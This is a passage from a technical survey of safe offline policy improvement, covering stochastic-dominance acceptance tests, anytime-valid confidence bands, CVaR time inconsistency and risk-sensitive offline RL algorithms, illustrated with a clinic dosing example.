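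The alternative is to restrict the range of returns. Bands of half-width 0.01 are narrow enough to certify that, for every x in [4, 6), C is no more likely than the baseline to have a return of x or less. This is a useful guarantee because it covers the baseline's bad episodes. Restricting the test to low returns doesn't help D, because its CDF coincides with the baseline's between 4 and 8. D would pass on [8, 10), but that range excludes the low returns that a safety test is meant to compare. Any restricted certificate also needs a separate limit on the probability of returns below the range. For C, the band limits the probability of a return under 4 to at most 0.01.

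### Which hypothesis the test presumes

Economists have tested for dominance for decades, mostly to compare incomes or investments. Most of their tests take dominance as the null hypothesis, but Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues stress that failing to reject it is not evidence of dominance. An acceptance rule based on such a test would adopt a candidate unless the data showed that it did not dominate the baseline. A clinic with twenty patient-weeks on record could rarely reject the null hypothesis, so it would adopt almost any candidate, and collecting less data would make adoption easier. Other tests take equality as the null hypothesis and strict dominance as the alternative, but both can be false, as they are for policy B and the baseline.

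Safe policy improvement needs non-dominance as the null hypothesis, so that only evidence of dominance leads to a change of policy. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) uses this null for data on poverty in Australia and notes that few tests do. *Posterior Probabilities for Lorenz and Stochastic Dominance of Australian Income Distributions* (2020) reports Davidson and Duclos's 2013 finding that, with continuous distributions, a test can never reject non-dominance unless it restricts the range of outcomes it compares.

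Some of these tests use the minimum t-statistic. At each return in the range, the test divides the estimated difference between the CDFs by its standard error, and it declares dominance only if the smallest of these ratios exceeds the critical value. This needs no union bound. If dominance fails, it fails at some return, and a wrong declaration requires an error at that return, which has probability at most δ. The same reasoning applies to an acceptance test in which the candidate must pass every condition on a list fixed in advance. Each condition can have its own bound at error rate δ, which is tighter than a bound derived from a confidence band over the whole distribution. The wider band is useful when the user wants to choose the condition after seeing the data or report the whole distribution.

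Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues propose a different relaxation, which measures the share of ranks at which the new treatment is worse. In one of their examples, the old treatment gives a standard normal outcome and the new one has mean 0.337 and standard deviation 1.5. The new treatment has a higher mean but is worse at 25% of ranks. This index has a serious flaw for safety, because it doesn't account for which ranks are worse or by how much. B is worse than the baseline at 5% of ranks and C at 10%, so B scores better on the index, even though B returns 0 instead of 4 in the worst 5% of episodes.

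### Testing several candidates

The test above allows one candidate. A clinic may have several, perhaps from different algorithms, and may not want to test only the one that looked best in training. The simplest correction gives each of J candidates an error rate of δ/(2J) in step 3, and all share the baseline's curve. If the width of the band grows like √ln(1/δ), as in DKW, going from 1 candidate to 100 at a total error rate of 0.025 across candidates takes about 2.2 times as many episodes to keep the same width.

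If the training data suggest a natural order for the candidates, such as from the smallest change in dosing to the largest, the clinic can test them in that order, each at the full error rate δ, and stop at the first failure. A wrong acceptance then requires the first bad candidate in the order to pass, which has probability at most δ. But one unlucky early failure blocks all the later candidates.

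Tests of different candidates on one log are strongly dependent because they reweight the same episodes. E-values are convenient for such tests. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, in which case, by Markov's inequality, it reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. Waudby-Smith and colleagues note that e-values allow control of the false discovery rate, the expected share of acceptances that are wrong, under any dependence. Controlling this rate is not enough for a clinic that will deploy a single policy. If 20 candidates pass and one is bad, only 5% of the acceptances are wrong, but the bad candidate may be the one with the highest estimated return. The clinic needs to control the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of any wrong acceptance. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (2025) develops e-value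 methods for doing this over a fixed set of hypotheses.

### Looking again as the log grows

A clinic whose test abstains will collect more records and try again. An ordinary band covers the truth with probability 1 − δ only at one sample size fixed in advance, so each retest adds another chance of error. In *Betting on Bets* (Arnold, Choe and colleagues, 2026), the error rates of three classical dominance tests soon passed the nominal 5% under continuous monitoring and kept rising.

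Their own test stays valid no matter how often the user checks the results. In it, an imaginary gambler bets against the claim that a candidate dominates the baseline. For a threshold z, she stakes part of her wealth on each pair of episodes, winning if only the candidate's return is at or below z and losing if only the baseline's is. If the candidate dominates, no such bet is profitable on average, and the chance that her wealth ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%. The test spreads the stakes over many thresholds and shifts them toward those where dominance seems to fail. In a simulation where the two CDFs differed only over the lowest fifth of the range, it rejected dominance after 110 observations on average, while sequential tests based on CDF bands needed between 390 and 3,800.

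Given episodes from both policies, such a test can quickly show that a candidate does not dominate, but it can't justify adopting the candidate. For the reverse problem, showing that a candidate does dominate, Arnold and colleagues prove that no single e-value works against every case of dominance. Their tests eventually succeed only on a restricted range where the CDFs differ by at least some fixed ε, and for continuous outcomes they return to using bands.

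Waudby-Smith and colleagues built the first such band for an untried policy, valid at all sample sizes and all quantile levels at once. It allows what they call gated deployment, in which the old policy keeps collecting data and the new one replaces it as soon as there is enough evidence. The band doesn't require bounded importance weights, and the behavior policy may change over time. At 10,000 episodes with an average squared weight of 4, their formula gives a half-width of about 0.13 near the 10% quantile. That is close to the 0.136 computed earlier from the single-look bound of Huang and colleagues with weights of up to 10, and both are too wide to be useful for a 10% CVaR. The results of Waudby-Smith and colleagues cover one decision per episode, and they left sequences of decisions as an open problem.

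*Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, October 2026) drops the assumption that episodes are independent. Each new return splits one of the intervals between earlier returns, and the width of the band at x depends on how many times the interval containing x has been split. For independent continuous data, this count grows only like ln t, where t is the number of returns, so the band shrinks at the rate √(ln t / t). At 10,000 unweighted returns and δ = 0.05, the count at a typical point is about 18 and the half-width is about 0.03, compared with 0.014 for a DKW band checked only once. In the worst case, every new return lands in the interval containing x, and the band gives no information at x.

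Hultberg and colleagues also give a version for weighted data that requires only non-negative weights with mean 1 given the past. A whole episode's weight meets this condition, so the band can be used for sequences of decisions, although long episodes still produce very uneven weights. When conditions change over time, the band covers the average CDF over the log's history. If a clinic's patients have become sicker, the band could be accurate for that average but wrong for next month's patients.

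These bands can be checked any number of times for one fixed candidate. If the clinic learns a new candidate from the growing log each month, each candidate needs its own band, starting with the episodes collected after it was selected. Giving the k-th candidate an error rate of δ/(k(k+1)) keeps the total at or below δ no matter how many candidates are tested, which a fixed monthly rate cannot do. At δ = 0.05, the twentieth candidate's error rate would be about 0.0001.

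## Why state-by-state improvement preserves dominance but not CVaR

An acceptance test takes the candidate policy as given. Most algorithms that produce candidates improve the behavior policy β one state at a time, repeatedly finding a state where another action looks better and switching to it. These local improvements add up to a better policy when policies are judged by average return, but when they are judged by their return distributions, whether this holds depends on the criterion.

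Suppose that in every state, taking one action from the new policy π and then following β gives a mean remaining return at least as high as following β throughout. Taking a second action from π before returning to β cannot lower the mean, because wherever the first action leads, the second is at least as good as following β. Repeating this argument shows that π has a mean return at least as high as β's from every state. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) gives the standard proof, which uses the Bellman operator of π. This operator maps the mean returns of a continuation to the mean returns of taking one step of π and then following that continuation. The proof works because the operator is monotone, meaning that raising the continuation's mean returns in every state never lowers the resulting mean returns in any state.

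### The proof for dominance

The distributional Bellman operator does the same with whole return distributions. For a given continuation, let F(x; s) be the CDF of the remaining return from state s, and S(η; s) its expected shortfall below a target η. When π acts once, earns R and moves to s′, the operator applies the earlier recursion for the CDF and its counterpart for the shortfall, replacing

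F(x; s) with E_π[ F((x − R)/γ; s′) ]

S(η; s) with γ · E_π[ S((η − R)/γ; s′) ].

Both right-hand sides are averages with non-negative weights, so if one continuation has a CDF at or below another's at every return and in every state, applying the operator to both preserves that ordering. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves this first-order case as a step toward a convergence theorem. The same argument applied to the second line gives the second-order case.

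The rest follows the proof for the mean. Suppose that in every state, one step of π followed by β dominates β. Applying the operator to both sides shows that two steps of π followed by β dominate one step of π followed by β, and therefore dominate β. Repeating this argument shows that n steps of π followed by β dominate β for any n. If episodes end within n steps, the proof is complete. If they don't, anything after step n changes the return by at most γⁿ times the range of possible remaining returns, and this bound shrinks to zero as n grows. Dominance of either order still holds in this limit and after averaging over starting states.

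Small violations of dominance in individual states can add up. If the expected shortfall in each state rises by up to ε, the shortfall of the whole policy can rise by ε + γε + γ²ε + ⋯ = ε/(1−γ), or 20ε at γ = 0.95. Discounting doesn't shrink differences between CDFs, so first-order violations of up to ε per state can reach nε over n decisions.

The argument suits logged data because the log already contains β's continuations. If the state is Markov, the remaining returns after each logged use of a dose in a given state are direct samples of "this dose, then β". They need no importance weights, so the exponential growth with episode length disappears. However, the comparison must hold in every state where π differs from β, each with a small share of the total margin. A first-order margin of 0.05 split over 20 decisions leaves 0.0025 for each. By the one-sided DKW bound used earlier, a half-width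 of 0.0025 takes about 295,000 uses of the new dose in each such state, before any correction for the number of states. That is 400 times as many as a half-width of 0.05 takes. The data requirement grows with the square of the episode length, which is much slower than exponential growth, but most clinics still could not meet it.

*Stochastically Dominant Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Martin, Lyskawinski and colleagues, 2019) uses second-order dominance to choose actions. It represents each action's return distribution by N equally likely values. One action dominates another if, for every k from 1 to N, the sum of its k lowest values is at least as high as the other's. When no action dominates all the others, the agent picks at random among the actions with the highest mean. A safe learner should keep β's action in that case, because a random choice would break the premise of the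 proof.

### A coin flip that breaks CVaR

Suppose each episode starts with a fair coin flip that leads to a "heads" state or a "tails" state, with one decision left. The baseline always returns 4. The new policy does the same in the tails state, but in the heads state it returns 3 with probability 0.05 and 5 with probability 0.95. The worst tenth of the heads returns is half 3s and half 5s, so the 10% CVaR there is still 4, and the new policy passes a 10% CVaR test in both states.

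Over all episodes, 2.5% return 3, 50% return 4 and 47.5% return 5. The worst tenth consists of the 3s and a further 7.5% of episodes that return 4, so the 10% CVaR is 3.75. In the heads state alone, the worst tenth also included 5s, which offset the 3s. Over all episodes, 4s from the tails state replace those 5s.

The loss in overall CVaR can be arbitrarily large. With returns of −36 and 44 instead of 3 and 5, the heads state still has a 10% CVaR of 4 and its mean rises to 40, but the overall CVaR falls to −6. Adding a test of the mean in each state would not detect the loss.

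A policy change can also lower the overall quantile even if it raises the quantile in one state without lowering it in any other. Suppose the tails state returns 0 with probability 0.15 and 4 otherwise under both policies. In the heads state, the old policy always returns 4, while the new policy returns 0 with probability 0.09 and 5 otherwise. The 10% quantile rises from 4 to 5 in the heads state and stays at 0 in the tails state, but the overall 10% quantile falls from 4 to 0.

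A formula for the overall CVaR explains the difference from dominance. If state s occurs with probability p(s), the overall CVaR at level α is the smallest value of

Σ p(s) · (α(s)/α) · CVaR(α(s); s)

over all choices of levels α(s) whose average Σ p(s)α(s) equals α. In the coin-flip example, the minimum is at 5% for heads and 15% for tails. The heads state passes at 10%, but its 5% CVaR has dropped from 4 to 3. Second-order dominance in each state covers every level, so it covers whichever levels the minimum selects.

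### Rollouts that mix the two policies

Learners often judge a new action with a rollout that takes it once and then follows the old policy. If they compare CVaR at one level from the state where the action occurs, a new policy can pass in every state and still have a worse CVaR over whole episodes. The comparison has to start at the beginning of the episode, and even then it applies only to the mixture of policies that the rollout followed.

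Two changes can each pass a CVaR test alone but fail it together. Suppose β returns 0 in 10% of episodes and 10 in the rest, so its 10% CVaR is 0. The first change affects a fifth of the episodes that return 0, replacing the 0 with −2 or 4 at equal odds. Alone, it raises the CVaR to 0.2. The second change affects only the episodes that return 10. It lowers the return to 1 in 2% of all episodes and raises the remaining 10s to 11. Alone, it raises the mean and leaves the CVaR at 0. Together, the two changes lower the CVaR to −0.1, because some of the 1s now fall in the worst tenth. This can't happen with second-order dominance, which requires that the average shortfall below a target not increase for any target. Because the changes affect different episodes, their effects on the shortfall add up, so if neither change raises it at any target, the combination doesn't either.

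### Static, dynamic and iterated CVaR

The CVaR of whole-episode returns is a static risk measure. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, distinguish it from two alternatives that fit state-by-state learning more easily. A dynamic risk measure applies a measure M again at every step:

M( R₀ + γ·M( R₁ + γ·M( R₂ + ⋯ ) ) ).

An iterated rule estimates each action's ordinary return distribution but picks the action with the highest CVaR of remaining return, using the same CVaR level in every state.

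Dynamic CVaR can be far lower than static CVaR. Suppose each of two independent steps pays 0 with probability 0.1 and 5 otherwise. The static 10% CVaR is 4.5, because both steps pay 0 in only 1% of episodes. The dynamic 10% CVaR is 0, because it is computed from the worst tenth of outcomes at each step. Dynamic CVaR can also be higher than static CVaR. In the coin-flip example, the new policy has a dynamic CVaR of 4, since both states have a CVaR of 4, but its static CVaR is 3.75.

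Dynamic measures do have the monotonicity that the improvement proof needs. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) defines the relevant property, time consistency. If two plans have the same cost now and one is no riskier from the next stage onward, whatever happens in between, that plan must also be no riskier today. State-by-state improvement therefore works for a dynamic measure, but the guarantee is no longer about the worst 10% of patients' weeks.

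Static CVaR is time-inconsistent. If the 3 in the coin-flip example is changed to 3.1, the gamble in the heads state has a 10% CVaR of 4.05, so an agent that reconsiders there will prefer it to a certain 4. Before the coin flip, the same agent would reject the gamble because it lowers the overall CVaR from 4 to 3.775. The iterated rule takes the gamble. Moghimi and Ku point out that this rule need not optimize either the static or the dynamic measure, although many risk-sensitive offline algorithms use it.

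An agent can follow the static plan only by committing to it in advance. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) cites a 2016 result by Godin that such a plan is consistent with a conditional CVaR whose level changes over time. The levels are hard to derive, so the paper treats its static agent as committing in advance.

### Adding the reward so far to the state

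A better remedy starts from the earlier formula CVaR(α) = max over η of [η − S(η)/α]. For a fixed target η, maximizing the bracket means minimizing the expected shortfall S(η), which is an ordinary average over episodes. The amount still needed to reach the target depends on the reward earned so far. Without discounting, for example, an agent that aims for 10 and has earned 3 needs another 7. State-by-state improvement therefore works again if the state includes the reward so far or, equivalently, the remaining target.

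In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) call this extra variable the stock. It starts at c = −η and becomes (c + R)/γ after each reward. They credit this idea to Bäuerle and Ott's 2011 work on CVaR. Their method finds a policy for every state and stock, then searches a grid of starting targets for the one with the highest CVaR. Errors in the shortfall matter more when α is small, because the CVaR formula divides them by α. If the best policy always returns 1 and the computed policy returns 0 in a tenth of episodes, the computed policy's shortfall is at most 0.1 larger at any target, but its 10% CVaR is 0 instead of 1. The paper's bound on the CVaR error omits this factor of 1/α.

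The target also explains why the agent changes its mind after the coin flip. In the heads state alone, the best target is 5, and the expected shortfall is 0.095 for the gamble and 1 for the certain 4. Over all episodes, the best target is 4, and the expected shortfall is 0.045 for the gamble and zero for the certain 4.

Safe policy improvement needs only one starting target, the α-quantile η of the baseline β's return, where β's CVaR equals η − S(η)/α. Suppose that in every state, and for every remaining target that can follow from η, taking one action from π and then following β gives an expected shortfall no larger than that of following β throughout. Then π's expected shortfall at η is no larger than β's, and its CVaR is at least as high. The clinic can estimate η from its own returns. Because β ignores the reward so far, the clinic can use the same logged continuations to estimate the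 shortfall for every remaining target.

The resulting policy may give different doses to two patients in the same medical state because one has had a worse week so far. Once a patient's reward is safely above the target, a pure CVaR objective also scores a good outcome no higher than a mediocre one. Moghimi and Ku consider this neglect of the upside a major drawback of CVaR, and optimize spectral measures that can also give weight to ordinary outcomes.

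Another approach adds the current risk level, rather than the reward so far, to the state. Risk levels lie between 0 and 1, so they are easy to put on a grid. But *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) reviews counterexamples in which this approach fails to find the optimal policy, and proves that no single policy of this kind can be optimal for every starting level.

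### Which objectives dynamic programming can optimize

Ávila Pires and colleagues identify the conditions that make such state-by-state methods work. The main one is indifference to mixtures: if the objective scores one set of return distributions at least as high as another in every state, it must also do so when the state is chosen at random. The coin flip shows that CVaR lacks this property. The objective must also rank distributions the same way after all returns are multiplied by γ. If the objective lacks either property, there are environments in which a policy that looks optimal at every step is suboptimal overall.

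Expected utilities are always indifferent to mixtures. The table shows what the theory guarantees for several objectives when the state includes the stock.

| Objective | Fixed horizon | Discounted, no fixed horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | Yes | Yes |
| Expected shortfall below a target (used for CVaR) | Yes | Yes |
| Probability of exceeding a target | Yes | No |
| Expected squared distance from a target | Yes | No |
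| Any other expected utility | Yes, if undiscounted | Only under further conditions |
| CVaR of the remaining return, compared in each state | No | No |

The third row matters for quantile tests, and a small example shows why its entry is "No". An agent whose goal is a return above zero can either wait and earn nothing, or act, earn 1 and end the episode. Waiting once and then acting still achieves the goal, so waiting looks as good as acting at every step, but an agent that always waits never achieves it. The guarantee for discounted problems therefore also requires that small changes in the return distribution cause only small changes in the objective.

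The dominance gap of Cen and colleagues is the largest amount, across all targets, by which the candidate's shortfall exceeds the baseline's. This gap satisfies the continuity condition, but Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that only expected utilities are both continuous in this sense and indifferent to mixtures. The gap generally isn't an expected utility, so a learner can't reliably minimize it state by state. The learner can instead require dominance in every state, which is stricter than necessary, or impose dominance on the policy as a whole.

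Distributional dynamic programming is a planning method and needs known transition and reward probabilities. Ávila Pires and colleagues also trained a neural-network version, which learned by collecting its own data in gridworlds and the Atari game Pong. A clinic with only a log doesn't know these probabilities and can't experiment.

### Dominance as a linear constraint

Haskell and Jain (2018), in *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*, impose second-order dominance on the whole policy and find the best policy by linear programming. Their variables are occupation measures: x(s, a) is the long-run share of time that the process spends in state s taking action a. The program maximizes Σ x(s, a)·r(s, a) subject to

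Σ x(s, a) · max(η − z(s, a), 0) ≤ E[max(η − Y, 0)]

for every possible value η of a benchmark Y. Here r is the reward to maximize and z is a per-step reward, possibly the same one, whose distribution must dominate Y. Further linear constraints make the shares sum to 1 and make the flow into each state equal the flow out. The policy then takes action a in state s with probability proportional to x(s, a).

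The constraint applies to the distribution of single-step rewards pooled over time, not to the distribution of episode returns. Suppose 1% of hourly glucose readings are dangerously low. In 100 patient-weeks of 168 readings each, one patient could have all 168 low readings, or most patients could have one or two. The program treats these cases the same, although the worst week is far worse in the first. Haskell and Jain's version for discounted rewards has the same limitation, because it adds up the shortfalls of individual steps. A reward of 10 followed by one of −10 counts as a shortfall of 10 below zero, although the undiscounted total is zero.

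If episodes have a fixed length and the state includes the reward so far, the return is known at the final step. The probability of each return is then a sum of the program's variables, so dominance over the baseline's return distribution is again a set of linear constraints. The program is much larger, though, because it needs a copy of every state for each possible value of the reward so far.

Solving the program also produces a utility function. Each constraint has a multiplier, which is positive only if the constraint binds. Together the multipliers define an increasing concave function u, and the optimal policy is also optimal for the ordinary reward r + u(z). The user therefore supplies a benchmark rather than a degree of risk aversion, and the bends in u show which targets limit further improvement.

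All this requires knowing the transition probabilities. If they are estimated from logged data, the solution is guaranteed to satisfy the dominance constraint only in the estimated model.

### A gradient method that waits for the gap to improve

The search algorithm of Cen and colleagues needs no model and moves to a new policy only if that policy clearly dominates the current one. In each round, it runs the current policy and a trial copy for N episodes each and finds the target η at which the trial policy compares worst with the current one. It then changes the trial policy to make episodes that fall far short of η less likely. It switches to the trial policy only when the estimated gap is at or below −ε/2.

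The algorithm can preserve dominance over β even though it never compares later policies with the original one. By the triangle inequality, the gap between a policy and β is at most the sum of the gaps along any chain of policies connecting them. If the search starts from β and every accepted step has a true gap below zero, the final policy therefore dominates β over the chosen range of targets. As written, however, the algorithm adopts the policy one gradient step beyond the one it has just tested, so a strict guarantee would need another test.

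The acceptance rule is also stricter than dominance because it requires a clear improvement at every target in the range. Policies C and D from the earlier table both dominate the baseline at second order, but their expected shortfall at a target of 8 equals the baseline's, so neither could replace the baseline if the range includes 8.

Cen and colleagues prove that the search converges quickly if the gap is a convex function of the policy's parameters. They justify convexity for problems such as portfolio choice, where the parameters don't affect which outcomes the algorithm samples. In reinforcement learning, the policy determines which episodes occur, so this justification doesn't apply, and the search may stop even though another policy dominates the current one by a wide margin. The number of episodes required is a more practical obstacle. For targets between −1 and 1, their error bound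 requires about 800,000 new episodes from each policy to estimate a single gap to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, although the bound is probably loose.

A clinic cannot run trial policies on patients to measure these gaps. If it instead estimated the gaps from reweighted logged returns, every round would reuse the same episodes, and the chain of estimates would no longer guarantee anything about the true environment. The method can still propose a candidate policy offline, but the guarantee has to come from the held-out test.

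## Offline algorithms that optimize the lower tail

A candidate for the acceptance test can come from any learner, including one that maximizes the mean. Several offline algorithms maximize CVaR or another tail measure instead. Some have proven error bounds, mostly for single decisions or small state spaces. Others train neural networks on larger problems, where the evidence is experimental.

### Pessimistic learning for a single decision

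When Chandak and colleagues introduced UnO in 2021, they left policy improvement to future work. Wan and colleagues take that step for problems with one decision per patient. Their learner searches a class of deterministic rules, for example all rules that give a higher dose when a weighted sum of the patient's measurements exceeds a threshold:

1. For each rule π, estimate the CDF of returns by reweighting the log, counting patients without overlap as having the worst return.
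2. Compute a radius R(π) such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule's true CDF is within its radius of the estimate.
3. Return the rule with the highest M(F̂_π) − L·R(π), where M is the tail measure and L is the most that M can change per unit of error in the CDF.

For CVaR at level α, L is the range of possible returns divided by α. With n patients and m treatments, the radius for the basic estimator is

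R(π) = (σ + 2) · √( (8/n) · [ ln(20/δ) + d·ln(nm²) ] ) + r.

As before, σ grows when the rule assigns treatments that were rare in the log, and r is the share of patients without overlap. The new term d measures how flexible the class of rules is, and equals 10 for linear rules with nine measurements and a threshold. The radius includes d because the learner searches the whole class on one dataset.

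Step 3 maximizes a lower bound on M, so a rule whose estimate is high only by chance gains little if its radius is large. Wan and colleagues prove that the chosen rule falls short of the best rule in the class, π*, by at most 2L·R(π*), so the log has to cover only π* well. If β gives each treatment π* chooses a probability of at least b, the shortfall is at most a constant times L·√(d·ln(nm²)·ln(20/δ)/(nb)). This bound shrinks like 1/√n, the same rate as for the mean.

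Wan and colleagues conclude that no learner can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. But their lower bound applies to the distance between return distributions, and they extend it to CVaR by assuming that the best policy first-order dominates the others. A policy can maximize CVaR without dominating the others. Among the toy policies, for example, C has the highest 10% CVaR but does not dominate D.

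The constants are a bigger problem in practice. Suppose existing practice gives a standard dose to 90% of patients and a higher dose to a random 10%, with d = 10 and δ = 0.05. With 10,000 patients, the penalty on the 10% CVaR is so large that the learner can recommend the higher dose to fewer than 1% of patients, no matter how well patients did on it. With 100 million patients, giving everyone the higher dose would still add a penalty of 36% of the range of returns. If existing practice gave both doses equally often, every rule would have the same penalty, and the learner would maximize the estimated CVaR. A user could shrink the penalty by hand, but the proof would no longer apply.

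The estimated CVaR is also piecewise constant in a rule's parameters, so ordinary gradient methods can't maximize it directly.

### Sequences of decisions

For sequences, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, estimate a model of the environment instead of reweighting whole episodes. Their objectives have the form

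max over η of [ η + E[u(X − η)] ],

where X is the return and u is a concave utility. Setting u(t) = t gives the mean. Setting u(t) to t/α for negative t and zero otherwise gives the familiar CVaR formula, η − S(η)/α. For the CVaR of whole-episode returns, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Estimate rewards and transition probabilities from their averages and frequencies in the log.
2. Work backward from the last step. For every state, action and remaining target, compute the expected utility in the estimated model and subtract a penalty of (2H/α)·√(2 ln(|S||A|HK/δ)/N).
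3. In each state, and for each remaining target, choose the action with the highest penalized value.
4. Choose the starting target that gives the highest penalized CVaR.

Here H is the number of steps, K is the number of logged episodes and N is the number of times that state and action appear in the log at that step. Including the remaining target in the state avoids the time inconsistency described earlier. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1 and be deterministic given the state and action, although an extension allows random rewards.

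With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's CVaR falls short of the best possible policy's by at most order (H²/α)·√(C*|S|/K), ignoring logarithmic factors and the error from using a grid of targets. C* is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the best policy reaches that state and takes that action to how often the behavior policy does. It is infinite if the best policy relies on an action missing from the log.

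These penalties are also very large. With 100 states, three actions, 20 steps, 10,000 episodes and α = 0.1, a state-action pair observed 1,000 times has a penalty of about 82, although no return can exceed 20. Reducing the penalty to 0.1 would take roughly 670 million observations of that pair.

Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound for every offline learner. It depends on C*, |S| and K in the same way, multiplied by a factor that depends on u. For CVaR, this factor is zero at every level below 1 − 1/(2H), which is 97.5% for 20 steps. The formula describes a reward that arrives with probability 1/(2H), so the worst tenth of outcomes contains no reward. The theorem therefore gives no minimum data requirement for a 10% CVaR.

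A second version of the algorithm reapplies the risk measure at every step. Its bound depends on coverage and data in the same way, but it concerns a nested value instead of the worst 10% of episodes. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) studies a nested objective of this kind without a fixed horizon. It uses the entropic risk defined earlier, where a larger a means more risk aversion.

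Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities P̂ from the log, starts with a value of zero in every state and repeatedly applies

V(s) ← max over actions of [ R(s, action) − (γ/a) · log Σ P̂(s′) exp(−aV(s′)) − penalty ],

replacing negative results with zero. The penalty for an action never seen in a state is 1/(1−γ), the largest possible return. For other actions it shrinks as the number of observations grows. After enough iterations, the algorithm returns the policy that picks the maximizing action in each state. The analysis assumes finitely many states, known rewards and independently sampled transitions.

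To come within ε of the best policy, the algorithm needs a number of transitions proportional to 1/ε² when ε is small. That number also contains the factor

( exp(a/(1−γ)) + exp(−a/(1−γ)) − 2 ) / a².

The same factor appears in a lower bound for all learners, so the exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case. At γ = 0.95, this factor multiplies the risk-neutral data requirement by 1.4 for a = 0.1, about 220 for a = 0.5 and over a million for a = 1. To illustrate the scale of a, an agent with a = 0.1 values a fair coin flip between 0 and 20 at 5.7, and one with a = 0.5 values it at 1.4.

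The upper bound also grows as the best policy's least-visited state becomes rarer, and it is infinite if that policy never enters some state. This is a problem for safety applications because a good dosing policy should almost never enter the most dangerous states. Bahrami and colleagues list removing this dependence as an open problem.

### Comparing with the behavior policy instead of the best one

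All three results compare the learned policy with the best policy. If the best policy is at least as good as β, a learned policy that is at most ε worse than the best is also at most ε worse than β, so ε could serve as the margin ζ. But a clinic can't calculate ε from these theorems, because ε depends on how well the log covers the best policy, which is unknown.

In Wan and colleagues' setting, the best rule in the class the learner searches could also be worse than β. When the environment is known, some deterministic rule always has a CVaR at least as high as that of a given randomized rule. CVaR is a maximum of averages, so the CVaR of a mixture can't exceed the average of its components' CVaRs. But the class the learner searches may not include that deterministic rule.

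The remedy is to add β to the candidates. Write M̂ for the estimated tail measure and R for the radius. If the learner chooses π over β, then

M(π) ≥ M̂(π) − L·R(π) ≥ M̂(β) − L·R(β) ≥ M(β) − 2L·R(β).

The first and last steps hold because the estimates are within their radii, and the middle step holds because the learner preferred π. Only the coverage of β matters now, and the log covers β perfectly. The importance weights for β are all 1, so the DKW inequality gives the radius of its estimate. With 10,000 patients and an error rate of 0.025, that radius is about 0.015, and the margin for a 10% CVaR is 30% of the range of returns.

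To remove the margin, the learner must compare π's lower bound with β's upper bound:

accept π only if M̂(π) − L·R(π) ≥ M̂(β) + L·R(β).

This acceptance test differs from the learning rule only in the sign in front of β's radius. A learner that maximizes lower bounds may switch to a policy because that policy has better data or a slightly higher estimate. Passing the test requires the estimated gain to exceed the uncertainty about both policies.

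The clinic could run this test on the data it used for learning, because Wan and colleagues' radii hold for every rule at once, but a separate test set is usually better. If β gives two doses equally often, d = 10 and there are 10,000 patients, the radius for the whole class is about 1.2, which is useless because an error in a CDF can't exceed 1. If the clinic learns from half the patients and tests one rule on the other 5,000, their bound for a fixed rule gives a radius of 0.27. That is still too wide for a 10% CVaR, so the clinic would need a tighter band.

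The same change of comparator works for sequential decisions. In the bound of Wang and colleagues, C* becomes 1 when β replaces the best policy as the comparator, and the number of state-action pairs replaces the number of states. Bahrami and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's true value is at least V, the value their algorithm computes. A clinic could use V as the lower bound in a test, but it would also need an upper bound on β's nested value. The clinic can't get that bound from the logged returns alone because, with discounting, the nested value depends on when the randomness occurs within an episode.

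### Neural networks that learn quantiles

The neural-network methods are actor-critic algorithms, in which a critic network estimates returns and an actor network chooses actions. *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause, 2021) introduced O-RAAC, and most later methods share its main parts.

The distributional critic takes a state, an action and a level τ and outputs the τ-quantile of the remaining return. For a logged step with reward r, training compares this output with a target, which is r plus γ times a randomly chosen quantile of the critic's own estimate for the next state. At τ = 0.1, the asymmetric loss penalizes an estimate above the target nine times as much as one equally far below it, so the estimate settles where about a tenth of the targets lie below it.

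The actor maximizes CVaR, estimated by averaging the critic's quantiles at levels drawn from 0 to α. It applies this objective to the remaining return from each logged state, so it follows the iterated rule described earlier.

To stay close to the data, O-RAAC trains a third network to imitate the logged actions. The actor may only add a limited adjustment to an action drawn from that network. Without this restriction, performance collapsed on nearly every dataset.

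*Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani, 2021) introduces CODAC, which restricts the critic instead. CODAC extends conservative Q-learning from the mean to the whole return distribution by lowering the estimated quantiles for actions that have high critic estimates but rarely appear in the log.

For problems with finitely many states and actions, Ma and colleagues prove that if the penalty is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learned quantiles are at or below the true ones at all levels, for all actions and all states in the log. The learned mean and CVaR are then lower bounds too. The log must contain every action in each of its states, and the CDF of returns must be smooth, with a slope of at least some ζ₀ > 0 over the whole range. The smoothness condition rules out tasks with only a few possible returns.

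The slope condition also makes the required penalty large. A CDF rises by 1 in total, so the minimum slope ζ₀ can't exceed 1 divided by the range of returns. With 100 states, three actions, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 observations of a state-action pair, the penalty for that pair must be at least 2.2 times the range, which makes the resulting lower bound valid but useless. Reducing the penalty to 1% of the range would take about 50 million observations of the pair.

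The neural-network version has no such guarantee, but in the tests Ma and colleagues report, its estimates were below the simulated values. The critic predicted a 10% CVaR of 59.9 on one simulated walking dataset, where simulation gave 85.6, and −127.8 on another, where simulation gave 265.3. O-RAAC's critic predicted an average return of about 770,000 on one dataset for a policy that averaged 118. A clinic therefore can't treat a critic's output as a bound without an independent check.

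### Critic errors and whole-episode risk

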